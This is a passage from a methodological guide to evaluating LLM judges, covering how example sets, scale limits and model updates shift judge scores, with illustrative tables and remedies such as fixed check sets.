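Estimating w requires varying the spread. With only the wide sets, an accurate judge that ignores the examples would look the same as one with a w of 1, because both would give an answer of quality 40 a score of 40.

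The ratings in this table are made up. Each stands for the average of many calls.

| Examples | Answer of quality 40 | Answer of quality 60 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| Wide, mostly low | 51 | 65 | 14 |
| Wide, even | 46 | 64 | 18 |
| Wide, mostly high | 44 | 60 | 16 |
| Narrow, mostly low | 47 | 68 | 21 |
| Narrow, even | 42 | 66 | 24 |
| Narrow, mostly high | 41 | 62 | 21 |

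Switching from mostly high to mostly low examples raises both answers' frequency values from 0.2 to 0.8, a difference of 60 points on the judge's scale. The ratings rise by 7, 5, 6 and 6 points, an average of 6. The weight on rank, c(1 − w), is therefore 6/60 = 0.10.

The two answers have range values of 0.4 and 0.6 in the wide sets and 0.3 and 0.7 in the narrow sets, so the gap between them grows from 0.2 to 0.4, or by 20 points. The average gap between their ratings grows by 6 points, from 16 to 22, so the weight on range, cw, is 6/20 = 0.30. Together, these results give c = 0.40 and w = 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. With real data, a least-squares fit would use all the conditions at once.

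The researcher should compare the accounts on answers that weren't used to fit them, because a model with more adjustable weights nearly always fits the data it was fitted to better. Suppose a third answer has a quality of 55 and gets a 62 without examples. The next table compares its made-up ratings with the predictions.

| Examples | Rating | Range-frequency | Pull toward the average | Interpolation |
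|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, mostly low | 62 | 61.7 | 62 | 55 |
| Wide, even | 59 | 59.7 | 62 | 55 |
| Wide, mostly high | 55 | 55.7 | 62 | 55 |
| Narrow, mostly low | 64 | 63.2 | 62 | 55 |
| Narrow, even | 61 | 61.2 | 62 | 55 |
| Narrow, mostly high | 58 | 57.2 | 62 | 55 |
| Average error | | 0.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

The first two answers scored higher when the average example score was lower. The best non-negative weight on that average is therefore zero, so the pull model predicts 62 everywhere. Interpolation does worst, partly because this judge tends to give high scores. Adding a constant to both models, fitted to the first two answers, reduces their errors to 2.5.

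The researcher should fit the model separately for prompts that show the examples' scores and prompts that hide them, because a pull toward those scores could cancel out contrast with the texts. If rank matters only when the scores are hidden, then showing them either helps the judge learn the scale or pulls its ratings in the opposite direction to the contrast.

### More answers or more calls?

The effect of the examples varies between answers, and repeating the calls doesn't reduce that variation. With n answers and k pairs of calls per answer (one call in each of two conditions), the standard error of the average effect is

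√(s²/n + e²/(nk)),

where s is the standard deviation of the true effect between answers and e is the noise in the difference between two calls. Suppose s is 8 points and e is 10. With 2,000 pairs of calls, 20 answers rated 100 times each give a standard error of 1.8 points, and 200 answers rated ten times each give 0.6. Even unlimited calls on the 20 answers could not get it below about 1.8. This is why the study of random prior scores by Kapetanovic and colleagues, which used only 20 answers, has wide intervals.

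The same reasoning applies to example sets and judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges' average self-preference in originality scores was no longer significant once the analysis allowed the effect to differ between judges. If the judge rates answers in batches, the batch is the unit, so Li and Ding resample whole batches to calculate their intervals.

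The analysis should also keep the sign of each change, so that it doesn't count noise as an effect. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tests both the size and direction of shifts, and notes that a shift too small to distinguish from a judge's noise can still have a consistent direction.

### Effects created by the ends of the scale

Suppose some examples would raise every score by 10 points, but the scale ends at 100. An answer at 50 moves to 60, while one at 95 only reaches 100. The examples seem to affect the weak answer twice as much as the strong one, but this interaction comes entirely from the scale's limit. It can occur even when the average score is well below 100, because some individual ratings reach the limit.

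In Sunkavalli's audit, which used a preregistered analysis, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Gaps like these can easily make judges seem to compress the scale more than they do. An essay that people scored near 1000 has little room to get a higher score from a judge. The human scores also contain errors, so the top fifth includes some essays that people overrated, and a perfectly accurate judge would score those lower.

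Sunkavalli dealt with the second problem by using English essays that two trained people had rated independently. He grouped the essays by one person's ratings and compared the judges' scores with the other's. The compression remained in two of the four essay sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the last. The limits of the scale could still explain part of the remaining compression.

The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage users' one-sided attachment to them, had two judges score the same conversations. The judges ranked the chatbots almost identically (correlation 0.98). But the second judge rarely gave a 0, which raised the average for the control conversations from 0.29 to 1.21 and left less room for the other conversations to score higher. In one group of 24 preregistered tests, 22 were significant with the first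 judge and 12 with the second. For two Claude models, the effects became negative.

Analysts can convert bounded ratings to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. A shift of 1 in log-odds moves a 50% acceptance rate to 73% but a 90% rate only to 96%, so the same underlying shift can produce unequal changes in the percentages. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, recommend models of this type for outcomes with few categories. For scores such as 1 to 5, *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the many-facet Rasch model. It estimates each judge's severity and doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

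A Tobit model is another useful check, because it treats a rating at the end of the scale as a sign that the underlying opinion may lie beyond it. *The As-If Machine* (2026) applied one to people's policy attitudes after they had read personalised AI stories. In one of its studies, the stories raised the share of answers at the top of the scale by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates of the effect were larger than the ordinary ones. A simpler option is to compare the share of ratings at or below each possible score, which doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. *Efficient Inference for Distributional Treatment Effects with Partially Observed Outcomes* (2026) develops this approach.

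In the spread test in the made-up data, the narrow set lowers the weaker answer's rating and raises the stronger one's with every skew. This result is harder to attribute to a ceiling or floor, which can shrink an effect but can't turn a shift in one direction into shifts in opposite directions.

### Changes in the judge itself

A team that changes its judge and its examples at the same time can't tell which change moved the scores. In Sunkavalli's audit, the judges' averages for 977 Brazilian essays ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below. On the English essays, the most lenient and most severe judges differed by 15–33% of the scale, while the two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

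Model updates caused shifts of similar size. All five version changes in the audit moved the average score by more than chance would explain. Scores fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 and rose by 125 between Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite. The 133-point drop is 13% of the scale, about twice the effect of skew in the made-up data.

An update can also change how widely the scores spread. Zhang and Yang found that Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of research proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. If someone had switched to this model and changed the examples on the same day, they might have blamed the examples for the identical scores. By contrast, in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge preferred the same versions of code as a human rater but scored them 2.8 times as far apart.

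Scores collected at different times may not be comparable, even under the same model name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later, the same model under the same identifier had a significantly different pattern of bias. Running all the conditions over the same period, in random order, spreads any such change evenly across them.

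### Which remedies remove which errors?

| Remedy | Error it removes | Error it leaves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same examples for everything compared | Differences between contexts | Shared shifts and distorted gaps | One small test in essay grading |
| Examples across the full quality range | Ties among answers better than every example | The effect of skew | Theory |
| A fresh prompt for each answer | Influence of other answers and verdicts | The effect of the examples | Indirect |
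| Averaging over several example sets | Quirks of a single set | Any shift the sets share | Theory |
| A fixed check set | None by itself, but it reveals shifts | Errors on new kinds of answers | Tested for model updates |
| Renewing examples as the policy improves | Ties at the top of the scale | Old and new scores no longer match | Theory |

**Using the same examples** for both systems in a comparison is the most important remedy, because even a small difference in how the judge treats them can reverse the result. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives the case of a judge that passes 90% of good outputs and fails 95% of bad ones. If an update raises the true share of good outputs from 63% to 65%, the judge's pass rate rises by 1.7 points. But if the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good outputs, its pass rate falls by 0.25 points. Using different examples for the two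 versions could easily cause that 3-point difference in how many good outputs the judge passes. In the only test of this remedy in essay grading, by Kubesch, Huber and Havas, a fixed set of three essays stopped the grades from following the latest examples.

The examples should cover the full range of quality, with the best at least as good as anything the policy is likely to write and the rest evenly spaced below it. This follows from range-frequency theory, but it may not be enough in practice. GPT-5 avoided the highest and lowest scores for clock drawings even with five examples of each.

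Scoring each answer in a fresh prompt prevents the judge from contrasting it with its neighbours or reacting to its own last verdict. Separate calls cost more, and the judge loses a second answer to the same question, which can help it score. A related test by Sunkavalli supports separate calls. When six judges scored each criterion in its own call, the halo effect (the tendency of one overall impression to influence every score) fell by about half, from a median correlation of 0.31 to 0.16. Leaving prior scores out of the prompt is also safer than warning the judge to ignore them, because the warning only partly worked.

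**Averaging over example sets.** Repeating a call with the same examples reduces noise, as it did for Lail and Markham, but doesn't reduce the shift those examples cause. Suppose the choice of examples moves an answer's score with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the noise in a single call has a standard deviation of 6. Averaging eight calls with one set leaves a typical error of √(25 + 36/8), or 5.4 points. Averaging one call with each of eight independently chosen sets leaves √((25 + 36)/8), or 2.8 points. If all eight sets consist mostly of weak answers, however, averaging doesn't remove the shift they share.

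Averaging the scores from a mostly low set of examples and a mostly high one works less well than using one even set. In the made-up data, averaging the scores from the two wide skewed sets gives 47.5 for the first answer and 62.5 for the second. The overall level is close to the even set's, but the gap between the two answers is 15 points instead of 18, because neither skewed set has an example that falls between them.

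**Re-scoring a check set.** Sunkavalli tested this method for model updates by scoring the same essays with the old and new versions. Scoring 20 essays would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays. A check set should also detect shifts caused by new examples in the prompt, though nobody has tested that.

If people have scored the check set, a developer can also use it to correct the judge. With 100 human-scored essays, subtracting each judge's average error reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Afterward it wrongly failed only 10%, but it now wrongly passed 16%. This kind of correction can't fix a change in the order in which the judge ranks the answers. In Zhang and Yang's experiments,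 using a single formula to convert all the old scores to new ones removed less than 8% of the disagreement over individual proposals.

During training, the policy's answers gradually become less like those in a fixed check set. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that the errors of unchanged judges depended on which version of a coding agent they were assessing. When 95% intervals were based only on the judges' verdicts, they contained the true difference between two versions 80% of the time. Intervals based on random samples of 80 tasks with real test results contained it 94.3% of the time, but they were about 15 percentage points wide. A developer should therefore keep adding recent answers with trusted scores to the check set.

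Developers should renew the examples when many answers start to tie at the top. In group-relative training, they should switch examples between batches, so that the judge scores each group of answers to the same prompt with the same examples. Scoring the check set with both the old and the new examples, on the same model version, lets the developer convert old scores and reset any pass mark.
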